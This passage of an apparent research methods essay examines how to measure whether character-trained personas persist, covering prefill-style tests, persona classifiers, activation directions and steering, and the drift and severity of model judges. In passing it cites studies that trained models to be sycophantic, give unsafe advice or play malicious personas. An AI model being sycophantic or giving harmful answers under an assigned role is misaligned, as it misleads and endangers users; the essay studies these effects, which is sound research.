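On average, the persona classifier recognised the trained personas more often than personas created in other ways. Models given a persona by a system prompt often reverted to generic assistant answers. Activation steering worked much better for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. Full character training also did better than its first stage alone.

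The first stage, distillation, trains the model to prefer a larger model's in-character answers to its own plain ones. The second stage, introspection, uses 12,000 texts that the model writes itself, of which 10,000 are reflections on its character and 2,000 are ten-turn conversations between two copies of it.

In a further experiment, the original model wrote the first answer, so the conversation began out of character. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the second answer. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores for that second answer, averaged over the 11 personas. A score of 1 means perfect recognition.

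| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection made the personas clearly more likely to return, but the reason is less certain. The fully trained models had received more training, including multi-turn conversations, while every distillation example had one prompt and one answer. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount and diversity of the introspective data to find out what helps.

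They call the experiment a prefill attack, but it doesn't measure token depth within an answer, because the trained model begins a new message and chooses its own first token. A persona that affected only the first few tokens of each message could still score well, because the rest of the message would follow the tone of its sarcastic opening. The experiment also tests only one later turn, and the first answer is however long the original model made it. Measuring a recovery curve would require starting the trained model's answer with out-of-character prefixes of several chosen lengths and having the model finish each one.

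The classifier was also trained to recognise the personas from answers by the same models it then evaluated, so it may treat habits of those models as part of the persona when a human reader wouldn't. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge possible bias and circularity from using models as evaluators, and give their preference and coherence experiments as examples. The concern applies here too, and human ratings of the second answers would help to settle it.

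### The same personas in an agent's e-mails

The May 2026 LessWrong post *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested ten of these personas outside ordinary chat. The models worked as agents, with a long system prompt, a list of tools and simulated tool results, until they sent an email. The same classifiers then classified the body of the email.

| Setting | F1 score, range over the three base models |
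|---|---|
| Chat, full character training | 0.86–0.94 |
| Agent's e-mail, full character training | 0.29–0.55 |
| Agent's e-mail, distillation alone | 0.18–0.26 |
| Agent's e-mail, no character training | About chance (0.09) |

Some of the persona survived in the e-mails, but much less than in chat, and the drop varied considerably between personas. The classifiers were trained on chat answers, so part of the drop could have come from lower accuracy on e-mails. In reply to a reader's comment, the post's author removed the agent instructions and asked the models only to draft the e-mail. Most of the drop came from the agent setting and a smaller part from the e-mail format, so classifier error is a less likely explanation for most of it.

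The system prompt, tool calls and results are rather like a very long prefix of out-of-character text before the e-mail. But the agent setting also changes the task and the format, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from length. A researcher could test this by varying the number of tool results while keeping the task the same.

The post presents its chat scores as a reproduction of the F1 scores from the "Tell me more" test, although its own models were answering a first message. Llama scored 0.94 on a first message and 0.95 after a plain first answer, Qwen scored 0.86 both times, and Gemma scored 0.91 and 0.95. The prompts and the number of personas differed slightly, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that one plain answer did little to lower the fully trained models' scores.

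Losses in a new setting may also follow a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one subject area and tested them in others. When training changed all the weights, the rates of the trained behavior inside and outside the training area often fell along a straight line after a standard transformation. Testing several versions of a persona, from weakly to strongly trained, could show whether recovery is similarly regular.

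### Long sessions

Conversations can put far more text before an answer than a 200-token prefill does. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of long programming sessions on a model's default assistant character. They copied a session of 1,242 user turns at 12 positions and asked a model the same 25 questions in each copy, then discarded the copies so that the questions couldn't influence answers at later positions. For comparison, the model answered the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

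For instance, a model declined to name a favourite programming language after filler but chose Python after the real session. On the five questions about coding, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower after the real session than after filler, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored about the same after both. The shift was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models tested.

Over a larger collection of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced positions and then declined slightly. Those runs gave the model a fixed window of text, so later positions didn't have longer prefixes, but a rerun with the full text showed the same pattern. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the general kind of text matters more than the order of events. The early shift is a reason to space the prefix lengths in recovery curves closely near the start,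 since a curve that began at thousands of tokens could miss the whole drop.

The absolute size of the shift is doubtful. Ding and colleagues compared five judges and found that the direction of the average shift depended on the judge, and the pooled shift was only about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models shifted most. Most of the 23 models also read a session written by a Claude model, so the result partly reflects how they respond to another model's style.

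Inserting about 78 tokens, with a reminder and an example of the required format, brought nearly all the models back close to the top score. The reminder stated outright that an AI assistant has no aesthetic preferences, so some of the models may simply have followed it. The study didn't test any version without assistant training, so it shows how context changes a trained character but can't give a recovery ratio.

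In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) compared models playing a persona with a baseline that had none. They used system prompts to assign eight fictional characters to seven models, generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and asked the same test questions after ten different lengths of dialogue, starting from none. The personas weakened as the dialogues grew longer, and the answers became more like the baseline's. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished persona answers from baseline answers had fallen by 41%.

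In these dialogues each persona continued its own text, as in the top row of the swap table. The characters faded even though their earlier answers had mostly been in character. They faded more when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when users interviewed them, and they faded less in larger models. But a prompted persona depends on a description that gets further away as the dialogue grows, while a trained persona is in the weights at every token, so its curve could look quite different.

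The training method can matter greatly over such distances. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained role-playing models in several ways and tested each with only a brief character description. Between 10 and 60 turns, consistency with the character fell from 82.0 to 60.0 after ordinary imitation training and from 86.0 to 74.0 after multi-turn reinforcement learning. With their own method, in which the model learns from long dialogues it has generated itself, consistency fell only from 88.2 to 83.0. Xu and colleagues think their model learned to recover from small lapses. Deliberately inserting a lapse at a chosen turn would test that explanation directly.

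### When continuing the opening is reasonable

A model that continues in a plain style after a plain opening may be doing what the user wants. Most readers would find it odd to get two serious paragraphs of legal advice and then be mocked. A low recovery ratio means that the model follows the existing text closely, and whether that is a fault depends on the trait. A developer might want warmth to return after a curt opening but not mind if jokes don't return.

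Comparing recovery within an answer with recovery in the next message helps interpret a low ratio. If a trait is absent for the rest of an answer but returns after "Tell me more", the model is probably keeping each answer consistent. If the trait is still absent in the next message, the earlier text has had a more lasting effect.

A prefix may also disrupt the model simply because the model would never have written it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar style by having other models reword the openings without changing the position. For three Claude models, the odds of identifying the text as inserted rose by a factor of 4.7 to 22.7. Rewording had little consistent effect on whether models returned to their usual preference, which depended mainly on content. The odds of the continuation departing from the opening were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the opening went against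 the model's preference as when it supported it.

These results are mildly reassuring for trait studies, but those studies often vary the style of the opening itself. One control is to use an in-character opening by a different writer. If the trained model still scores 80 after another writer's sarcastic opening, unfamiliar authorship alone isn't suppressing the trait. Another control is to generate many answers from the trained model and use the few plain openings. The model wrote these itself, but they will come mostly from questions that bring out little sarcasm, so the researcher has to compare continuations of plain and sarcastic openings to the same question.

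The judge can score other traits in the same continuations with little extra work. *Side Effects of Character Training* examines how training a model on one set of values affects its agreement with others. If a sarcastic model's hostility returns after a plain opening but its wit doesn't, the result might look like recovery if the judge scores only sarcasm.

A prefix changes the subject matter of an answer as well as its manner, and some subjects give more room for sarcasm. If the question is about a barking dog, an opening about noise regulations leads to different sentences from one about befriending the dog. The two models receive the same prefix, but their answers without a prefix may cover different content, which can also affect the gap between them. A language model can hold the content steady by writing in-character, neutral and opposite versions of each opening that make the same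 points in about the same number of tokens. Differences between their continuations then come mainly from manner. The questions also need long answers, because a 200-token prefix can cover everything worth saying about a barking dog and leave the model only a closing line to write.

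## Reading the trait from the model's activations at each position

Judges and classifiers score text that a model has already written. Researchers can also measure how far the model's activations lean towards a trait as it processes each token, which gives a number for every token without resampling. It is hard to tell whether that number describes the model or only the text it is processing.

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation, represents the token and information from earlier tokens. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A trait direction is the direction in that space from the average activation for responses without the trait to the average activation for responses with it.

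### From responses to a curve

*The Assistant Axis* used this method to measure how close a model is to its default character. The researchers had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as editor and jester. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role, and a judge removed those that didn't play the role. The researchers averaged the middle layer's activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses. The axis is the average activation for the model's default answers minus the average for the roles it fully played.

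For a single trait, the contrast is between responses with and without it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, generated 400 responses per trait from a small Llama model, using system prompts that asked for either the trait or its opposite. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 100. They kept the trait responses that scored above 50 and the opposite ones that scored below 50, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations.

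Projecting a token's activation onto the direction means multiplying the two lists number by number, adding the products and dividing by the direction's length. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for sarcastic responses and (1, 5) for plain ones. The direction is the difference between them, (3, −4), which has length 5. A token with activation (2, −1) projects to (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The sarcastic average projects to 1.6 and the plain average to −3.4. Rescaling so that the plain average is 0 and the sarcastic average is 1 puts this token at 1.08, slightly beyond the sarcastic average.

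The last step is to average the projections by position, for example over tokens 1–10 and 11–50 of many responses, because projections at single tokens are very noisy. In ordinary chat responses, the main persona directions in *The Assistant Axis* explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

### Curves over a conversation

The same study followed the three models through long conversations. Another model played the user in four domains (coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI), with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the response and across conversations, then projected the average onto the axis. The models stayed near their default character in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy.

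These curves have one point per turn, so they don't show how the trait changes with token depth within an answer. Each point also averages only the conversations that lasted that long, so the curve can change shape as shorter conversations drop out.

The topic of conversation is a bigger problem. The researchers embedded about 15,000 user messages per model and used them to predict the model's next position on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous position. A steady drift over 15 turns may therefore reflect a change of topic, such as from work stress to grief, with the model responding to each message as it comes.

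The researchers conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The R² of 0.10 for predicting the change in position is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If each message set the position and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message could explain only its own half of the variation in the change, giving an R² of 0.27 to 0.39. In real conversations, neighbouring messages are similar, so the latest one also predicts the previous position, and the two predictions largely cancel out in the change. We would therefore expect a low figure from a model that follows the topic. But the regression didn't include the previous position as a predictor, so it can't rule out that some drift also carries over. Asking the same question at different turns, as Ding and colleagues did in copied programming sessions, would test this more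 directly.

Whether the drift is sudden or gradual can also depend on the model. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) identified internal features of an immersed, theatrical state that sometimes appeared in the default assistant when users expressed strong emotion. A Gemma model entered this state immediately, while a Llama model drifted into it over several turns.

### How position affects the measurement

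Within one answer, a token's position can change its projection even if the trait is constant.

Researchers usually build a trait's direction by averaging activations over whole responses. In a 200-token response, the first five tokens make up 2.5% of the average, so the direction mainly reflects the trait in the body of an answer and may miss the form it takes in an opening such as "Oh yes". The mismatch between the tokens measured and the tokens used to build the direction was larger in Karny and colleagues' work. They projected activations from the last token of a system prompt, before the model had written anything, onto directions averaged over whole responses. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each direction, from the average prompt token, the average response token and the last prompt token, but used only the response average in its experiments.

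Danilov and colleagues give a reason to expect openings to differ from later text. They examined pronouns and the tokens between the user's message and the reply. About 60% of the features found only in story-writing disappeared when the model had to continue a story already underway, so those features had more to do with starting a story than continuing one. A depth study can build separate directions for tokens 1–10, 11–50 and 51 onward, then test each direction on the other positions, as with classifiers trained on openings, middles and endings.

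Activations also vary in size. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the norm (length) of the activation vector in seven models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the activation at the first prompt token could be disproportionately large. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
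|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 140% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 100% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 126% | 89.6% |

Size is therefore a serious problem for curves that include the prompt, and a smaller one for curves over an assistant-trained model's own response. The base model's 89.6% suggests that size may also distort comparisons between a persona and a model without assistant training.

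Dividing each projection by the length of the token's activation removes the effect of that length and seems to lose little information. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes, simple classifiers that use activations, to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. On a truthfulness test, the Llama Instruct probe was 81.6% accurate with the original activations, 81.1% after dividing them by their length, and 53.8% with only the length. Guessing gives about 50%.

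Punctuation and sentence length can also affect the average projection. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features for the Big Five personality traits were strongest either on trait-related words or at the ends of clauses and sequences. If mean-difference directions behave similarly, a persona that writes short sentences will have a higher average projection simply because it has more sentence endings per 50 tokens. Comparing full stops only with other full stops would reduce this effect.

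The choice of token can change a result considerably. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used probes on a small Qwen model's activations to detect whether it had just read a short-term choice, such as firefighting, or a long-term one, such as building a culture. They first took the activation at the prompt's last token, which is always the same line break. When they switched to the last token of the choice itself, the best probe's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the length of the mean-difference vector rose from 2.62 to 30.30.

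Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the earlier vector as essentially noise, but a probe reached 93% on it, which it couldn't have done on noise. Since the line break never changes, whatever the probe found there must have come from earlier tokens. The corrected token, the last word of the choice, is part of the text that distinguishes the two groups, so it is better for detecting what the text says but not necessarily what the model has carried forward. A depth study should fix its choice of tokens in advance and use the same kind at every position.

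Finally, averaging over more tokens reduces noise, which can make a trait look stronger, as with judges' scores for longer texts. If errors on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 4, a constant gap of 1 unit is 0.56 standard deviations of the average for a 5-token segment and 1.77 for a 50-token one. Using raw units or segments of equal length again avoids the problem.

### Trait words in the text, or a tendency to write more of them

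A high projection in the middle of a sarcastic answer may mean that the model is disposed to write more sarcasm, or only that its activations represent the sarcasm already on the page, as they would for sarcasm in a novel.

Several results show this problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues' agreeableness feature was active on words expressing empathy and compassion. They rewrote the texts with different vocabulary and syntax to check whether the features tracked meaning instead of wording. The conscientiousness feature distinguished the two poles as well as before, but the gap for neuroticism fell from 274 to 151 out of 500 pairs. Passing such a test shows only that a feature tracks the text's meaning.

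*The Assistant Axis* reports running Gemma's base model over role-playing answers written by the assistant-trained version. The main persona directions were nearly identical in the two models, so a model with no assistant training distinguishes characters in much the same way when it processes their words. A strong projection of a sarcastic model's answers onto a sarcasm direction is therefore, on its own, little evidence of what character training did.

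A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also supports this. Qwen 3 32B took part in a conversation designed to make it describe itself as conscious. In one version, the researchers held its activations near the assistant end of the axis while it was writing, but not while it processed the user's messages. Its projections differed greatly between the two versions on its own text but were nearly the same on the user's text. The paper suggests that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turn, but calls the result preliminary.

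### Running both models over identical text

The most useful control is to run the trained and original models on identical text by teacher forcing and subtract one projection from the other at every token. Both models process the same words, clause endings and topic, so none of these alone can produce the difference. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) applies the same principle to a single model given different background information, keeping the preceding response fixed so that differences in wording don't affect later predictions. No published study appears to have used this control for character traits, so it is still a proposal.

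The texts should include both the sarcastic model's answers and the original model's plain ones. The table gives made-up gaps between the two models, on the scale where 0 is the average plain response and 1 is the average sarcastic one.

| Tokens | Each model on its own answer | Both on the sarcastic answer | Both on the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 11–50 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
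| 51–100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 101–200 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When each model processes its own answer, the gap stays near 1.0, and the trait seems to last until the end of the response. On the sarcastic answer, the gap almost vanishes after 50 tokens because the original model's projection also rises. Most of the late gap in the left column therefore comes from the text. The trained weights still have an effect on the plain answer, which contains no sarcasm. There, the trained model's projection stays 0.4 above the original's up to token 200.

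The two texts serve the same purpose as the two openings in the swap test, except that neither model generates any text. The comparison also resembles per-token divergence, but it counts only changes along the trait direction, so a change in comma use should affect it much less.

The shape of the curve can suggest how training changed the model. *Where is the Mind?* points out that a LoRA can learn to add the same vector to the activations at every token. If that vector points along the trait direction, the gap will be about the same at every position. If training affected only the choice of opening, the gap would disappear soon after the opening.

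The comparison assumes that one direction suits both models, and whether it does depends on the type of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tracked the internal patterns behind repetition and sycophancy during further training. Imitation training moved these patterns substantially, while reward-based training changed the behaviour but left the patterns mostly in place. A direction taken from the original model may therefore miss part of the trait after imitation training. The researcher can build a direction from each model and draw the curve with both. If the gap appears with only one direction, the choice of direction may be producing it.

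As with prefills, the sarcastic model might react to the plain answer only because the text is unfamiliar. Running both models over unrelated text, such as a news report, would show whether the gap appears there too.

### Centring, random directions and steering

Centring by position removes effects that every response shares. The researcher runs the original model over a set of neutral answers, averages the projection at each position, and subtracts that average from both models' curves. If token 1 always projects high, this brings it back to zero. Centring each model on its own average would also remove the effect of training. Subtracting the same values from both curves doesn't change the gap between them, so centring helps with the individual curves but not with the identical-text comparison.

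Training changes many things at once, so two models may differ somewhat along almost any direction. Repeating the analysis with many random directions of the same length, for example 1,000, shows how large a gap arises by chance. This test is easy to pass, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction of interest. Repeating the analysis with directions for other traits is a harder test. If training in sarcasm moves the model just as far along the directions for formality and optimism, the curve isn't specific to sarcasm.

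*Shifting the Gradient* used both kinds of control in a related experiment. The researchers trained a Qwen model on malicious answers while adding a vector to its activations, to test whether this would keep it from acquiring the trait. With the vector for the malicious trait, the final trait score was 33.3, compared with 91.7 without a vector. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%.

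A direction might track a trait without influencing what the model writes. Steering tests for that influence, here by adding the direction to the activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities, and steering them towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a dangerous role.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues detected the short-term or long-term choice best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. On a scale from −10 to 10, their strongest push towards short-term thinking moved the answers by 5.7 points at layer 19 and by only 0.1 at layer 26. A researcher who steered only at the best layer for detection could wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect.

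Steering at every token also doesn't show that the activations at one position matter. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations only at chosen positions. In a second small experiment, *Where is the Mind?* edited the results that Qwen 3 32B had stored for its own earlier messages, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the model's average score for sounding like the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. A depth study could similarly remove the trained model's extra projection at tokens 1–50 and score what it writes afterwards.

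*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a check that needs less compute, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts and positions. It then ranks the vocabulary by how strongly a direction promotes each word. A sarcasm direction that promotes mocking words probably contributes to sarcasm as well as tracking it. Because the method averages over positions, it can't show where in a response the direction has this effect.

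### What a positive or a null result supports

Suppose that, on identical text, the trained model's activations at tokens 101–200 project higher on the sarcasm direction than the original's, the gap is larger than for other traits, and steering along the direction makes answers more sarcastic. The researcher can then conclude that training changed the model's internal state at those positions in a way related to sarcasm, beyond what the text explains. This is good evidence against the idea that training affected only the opening.

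An activation reading doesn't show how sarcastic the continuation will be. In *The Assistant Axis*, a model's position on the axis in one turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it gave harmful answers in the next. The roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. To draw a conclusion about behaviour from a gap of 0.4 in the readings, the researcher still has to generate continuations and score them.

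If there is no gap at the later positions, we can conclude only that the models don't differ detectably along this direction at this layer. The trait may take another form at those positions, or training may have moved it to a different direction. A direction's meaning can also depend on the character. *Where is the Mind?* describes a study in which a direction for how much the model likes a task was strong for creative writing in the default assistant and for phishing emails in a malicious persona.

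A positive control makes a null result more informative. The researcher uses a system prompt to ask the original model for sarcasm, then runs it over the same plain text. If its projection rises at tokens 101–200, the method can detect a disposition towards sarcasm there, so the lack of a gap in the trained model is stronger evidence that training didn't instil one at those positions. If the projection doesn't rise, the null result can't show whether training had an effect there.

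A steering test could fail because the model already shows the trait strongly and has little room to show more of it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built directions for 53 traits in two models. They classed a trait as natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. Curiosity was natural in both models, so a steering test of curiosity could fail for this reason. Sarcasm responded to steering in both models.

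Sometimes there is no direction to test because the model won't write the examples needed to compute it. One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the malicious examples for the contrast, so Zeng and colleagues took the direction from a further-trained version of the model, and it worked in the original. For a trained persona, such examples are easier to get, because the trained model writes them by default and the original model can process them as fixed text.

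## Keeping the judge's standard constant

A depth curve compares trait scores from different positions, so a score of 60 has to mean the same amount of sarcasm at token 20 as at token 200. Education researchers have long studied how examiners fail to score consistently, and their terms "severity", "drift" and "halo" also apply to model judges.

Severity is a judge's constant tendency to score lower or higher than a reference, such as a panel of people. A judge that always scores 10 points too low lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the judge is stricter at some positions than at others.

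Drift is a change in the judge's standard over time. Suppose a researcher scores short prefixes one week and long ones the next, and the provider replaces the judge with a stricter version in between. The long prefixes get lower scores, so the trait seems to fade.

Halo occurs when an overall impression, or one striking feature, makes a judge's separate scores more alike. If a judge reads a whole answer and then scores its four segments, the impression from the opening can affect the later scores. Suppose the segments deserve 80, 40, 40 and 40, but the judge places each later score halfway between the right value and the opening's score. The scores are then 80, 60, 60 and 60, which show a drop of 20 points instead of the real 40.

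A high correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores doesn't rule out these problems, because correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction by Thomas Eckes, gives an example from a German language examination. Two trained examiners marked the same 21 essays, and their marks correlated at 0.66. They gave the same mark only 24% of the time, and the same examiner was stricter in every disagreement.

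### An audit of twelve model judges

Sunkavalli measured these effects in 12 model judges from four providers, using 2,377 student essays. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and the other 1,400 were in English. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, except one that its provider withdrew before the English scoring began. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

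On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human scores to 189 below. All 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation would be almost useless for telling how severe a judge is. On the English essays, the judges' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

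Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all of them.

| Change of judge | Shift in the average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a researcher can't predict the direction from the model family. All the judges ran on one hosting service, and part of a shift could come from the service's software instead of the model.

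For four of the five shifts, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detection. The fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' scores varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, more than half of the 19-point shift. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7.

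ENEM graders score essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli tested whether asking a judge for each score in its own call would reduce halo, measured as the correlation between the judge's competency scores after accounting for the essay's overall quality. The median correlation across six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli added this test and the 20-essay check after registering the study's hypotheses, so both are exploratory.

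Several registered predictions failed. Correcting the judges' scores for severity did not reliably change which judges agreed best with people, although the test could have missed small changes in the ranking. Sunkavalli had also expected version changes to shift severity but not agreement with people. Agreement changed in four of the five cases, though the statistic used to measure it is partly sensitive to severity. Repeated scoring made the scores more stable but did not make them as accurate as a second human rater on most of the essay sets. A registered comparison suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained people, but a later check on the same essays suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli leaves the question open.

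Grading ENEM essays differs from rating traits because ENEM has an official marking guide with five defined competencies, and no comparable guide exists for warmth or sarcasm. Severity also depended on the task within the study, with some judges becoming stricter and others more lenient when asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same essays. The study gives good reason to expect shifts in trait scores, but their size has to be measured with the actual trait question.

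### When a single correction is not enough

A new version of a judge can do more than shift every score by the same amount. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on up to 348 machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient throughout, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although its written comments still fitted each one.

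A change like Qwen's is fairly easy to correct in a depth curve by adding a constant. A change like Gemma's might leave the judge's average score the same, but it would raise the scores of strongly sarcastic segments and lower those of mild ones, so a real drop from 80 to 40 would look steeper. After a change like Mistral's, nearly every curve would be flat, and no correction could recover the lost differences.

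### The many-facet Rasch model

Education researchers separate a text's quality from the judge's severity with the many-facet Rasch model. It works with ordered categories, so a researcher first divides the 0–100 trait score into bands, for example five bands of 20 points. For each band k above the lowest:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that the judge puts the text in band k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the band below. The text's trait level is θ, the judge's severity is α, and the threshold τ_k reflects how hard it is to reach band k from the one below. If θ is 1, α is 0.5 and τ_k is 0, the log-odds are 0.5, so a judge choosing between these two bands has a 62% probability of picking the higher one. Raising the severity to 1.5 reduces that to 38%.

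Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted this model to 17 model judges of news summaries, with an extra term for the quality being scored, such as fluency. A depth study needs a term for position instead:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_p − α_j − φ_jp − τ_k

The trait level at position p is now θ_p, and φ_jp is judge j's extra severity at that position. The Council of Europe guide treats drift the same way, with one term for time and another for each rater's change over time.

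With one judge, the new term can't be estimated from the scores alone. Suppose the trait level falls from 1 to 0 between the opening and the ending while the judge's standard stays the same. If the trait level instead stays at 1 and the judge's extra severity rises from 0 to 1, θ_p − φ_jp takes the same values as in the first case. The model then predicts the same probability for every band in both cases, so collecting more scores doesn't help. Adding a second judge shows whether one becomes stricter than the other at late positions, but if both become stricter by the same amount, the result still looks like a fall in the trait.

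Good model fit doesn't show that separate groups of scores are comparable either. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for software that fits these models, explains that groups of scores with nothing in common can move up or down relative to each other without changing the fit. A companion page, *Subsets*, gives the example of a test with seven essay prompts in which each candidate answers only one. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be the better writer or may have had the easier prompt.

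One can resolve the example by assuming that the groups of candidates are equally able on average, by assuming that the prompts are equally hard, or by giving the groups some texts in common. A depth study needs the third option. The first would mean assuming that the trait is equally strong at every position, which is the question under study, and the second would mean assuming that the judge is equally strict everywhere.

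### How anchor texts recover the real change

Anchor texts are a fixed set that the judge scores again on every occasion. Their wording never changes, so any change in their scores beyond random variation must come from the judge. In the example below, the judge scores openings in the first week and endings in the second, and becomes 8 points stricter in between.

| | Openings, week 1 | Endings, week 2 | Change |
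|---|---|---|---|
| True trait score | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Score the judge gives | 60 | 47 | −13 |
| Anchor texts | 50 | 42 | −8 |
| Score corrected with the anchors | 60 | 55 | −5 |

The researcher recovers the true fall by subtracting the anchors' change from the observed change, −13 − (−8) = −5. Without the anchor row, the observed fall of 13 points could be entirely real, or the trait could have risen by 2 points while the judge became 15 points stricter.

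The anchors add uncertainty. If the change in score varies between anchor texts with a standard deviation of 8 points, 20 anchors give the average change to within about 3.7 points at 95% confidence, and 100 anchors give it to within about 1.6. With 20 anchors, a corrected fall of 5 points is only just distinguishable from no change, even before counting the noise in the segment scores.

Scores for the original model give partial protection, because added severity lowers both models' scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. This fails near the ends of the scale. If the original model's text scores 5 for sarcasm, 8 points of added severity can lower it only to 0, so the gap in the example would shrink from 55 to 47, a fall of 8 instead of the true 5.

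The choice of anchors affects the size of the correction. Zhang and Yang found that the new Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their anchors but only 0.11 on a wider set of proposals. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors instead showed a smaller shift than the wider set, 0.45 compared with 0.73. A depth study should therefore take its anchors from the same kinds of responses it measures. The anchors should include strong, mild and absent forms of the trait at every text length, since a new version of the judge may treat long and short texts differently.

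Rescoring the same anchors doesn't reveal a bias the judge had from the start, such as a preference for longer text. Detecting such a bias requires texts of different lengths whose relative trait levels are known, either from human ratings or by construction, as in the shuffled-sentence control.

Checking the anchors many times over a long project produces false alarms. When Li (2026) simulated continuous monitoring in *Who Drifted*, an ordinary significance test repeated after every new anchor score raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A test designed for repeated checking did so in 3%. Detecting a real but small change of judge with that second test took many anchors. With 50 anchors, sampled at every twentieth item, it detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200, sampled at every fifth, it detected the change in 83% or 100%, depending on the dataset. A study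 with a single comparison planned in advance can use an ordinary paired test.

### A protocol for scoring

The researcher first fixes the judge's version and the full wording of its instructions. A hosted model's name may refer to different versions over time, so a dated version is safer, and an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine is safer still. Small changes to the instructions can also change the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports that listing the descriptions of the five scores from highest to lowest, instead of lowest to highest, changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset.

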